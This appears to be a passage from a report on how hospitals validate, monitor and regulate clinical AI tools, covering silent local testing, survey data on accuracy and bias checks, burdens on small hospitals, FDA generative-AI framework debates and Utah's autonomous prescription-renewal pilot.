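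The hospital next validates the tool locally. It can run the tool silently, scoring current patients without showing clinicians the results. In an invented example, a developer reports that its tool catches 80% of patients who are about to deteriorate. In a three-month silent test on 5,000 patients, 150 deteriorate. The tool flags 600 patients, including 90 of the 150. Its sensitivity is therefore 60%, and its positive predictive value is 15%, so nurses would have to check about seven flagged patients to find one who needs help.

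The committee might decide this is worthwhile on one ward, with a named nurse responsible for responding. It should also decide in advance when to stop, for instance if nurses have to check more than ten patients for each true case.

Monitoring continues after launch because accuracy can fall even if nobody changes the program. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends tracking missing data, how often clinicians override the advice, and accuracy in different groups of patients. If the laboratory in the example changes how it reports a test, the program may stop receiving the results. If only 45 of its next 600 alerts are correct, nurses are checking about 13 patients for each true case. The committee would switch the program off, tell staff to return to the previous procedure, and test the repaired version before using it again.

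Developer updates need similar care. *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* compares them to changes in a hospital's list of approved drugs. Someone should repeat the earlier tests on each new version and record who approved it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* adds that evidence for one version does not automatically apply to the next.

### How many hospitals check their models

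Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) used a 2023 survey of hospitals across the United States to find out how many tested predictive models on their own patients. The University of Minnesota, where Nong works, reports that 61% of the hospitals had checked their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients.

Among hospitals that used predictive models, the share that had checked most or all of them for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and the share that had done so for bias rose from 44% to 57%. The 2024 survey also gives higher figures, 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias, but these include hospitals that had checked only a few of their models. Nong's figures are close to the 2023 shares for most or all models, so comparing them with the higher 2024 figures would overstate the improvement.

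Only about half of hospitals answered the 2024 survey, and those with well-organised AI programmes may have been more willing to reply. The figures also do not show how good the checks were. A hospital that ran a three-month silent test and one that looked briefly at a few hundred old records could give the same answer.

### Protection, delay and cost

The main argument for local review is that a program can work well at one hospital and badly at another, as the Leeds program and Epic's first sepsis model did. Local review is more important for programs exempt from FDA review, since a hospital may be the first independent organisation to test them.

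Critics worry about delay and cost. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a poorly designed framework could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. Local review can add further delay, and hundreds of hospitals may repeat much the same test on the same product.

Small hospitals have the most difficulty testing models locally. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that local testing was more common in hospitals that had higher profit margins or belonged to larger systems. Nong told her university that hospitals with fewer resources buy products "off the shelf" that may not suit their patients. Local validation would help these hospitals a lot, but they are the least able to pay for it.

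Even with enough money, a small hospital may have too few patients to test a program usefully. If it sees ten cases of a condition in a year and the program catches eight, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 44% to 97%. If the program caught 80 of 100, the interval would run from about 71% to 87%. Small hospitals would need to pool their data or rely on tests at similar hospitals, and then check locally that the program receives the right data and that someone responds to its alerts.

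The history of these programs offers little evidence that regulation was the main obstacle to their use. QMR and IDx-DR were both on the market but little used, while mammography software spread quickly despite needing the strictest form of approval. But this evidence covers only products that reached the market, so it leaves out any useful programs that companies chose not to develop because of the expected cost of approval.

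RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Gottlieb wants Congress to create separate rules for AI that academic medical centres build and use themselves, as a compromise between regulating it like a commercial device and leaving it unregulated. This could spare those centres unnecessary work on their own tools, but it would not help small hospitals that buy theirs.

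In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued guidance for health care organisations of all sizes. They recommend that each organisation make specific people responsible for AI, test tools for risk and bias, monitor them after launch and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance is voluntary and does not provide the staff or data a small hospital would need to follow it.

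### Prescribing without a doctor

The old distinction between advising a doctor and acting alone is hard to apply to language models, because the same model can do either. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Its proposed framework, as the Chamber of Commerce describes it, would rate a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A program that drafts a note for a doctor to sign would therefore rank far below one that orders a drug. The agency received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

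It is also unclear who should regulate a program that does a doctor's job. In the United States, states license doctors and the FDA regulates devices. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah are an early test of such a program. The pilot, which the state announced in January 2026, covers about 190 common drugs and excludes those with a high potential for abuse. The program cannot start a new treatment. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then the program can renew drugs in that class on its own.

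Prescription renewals are a sensible place to start, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and a patient who runs out of it may be harmed. But even if doctors found no serious mistakes in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. To detect errors that uncommon, doctors would have to keep checking a sample of renewals after the system began to work alone.
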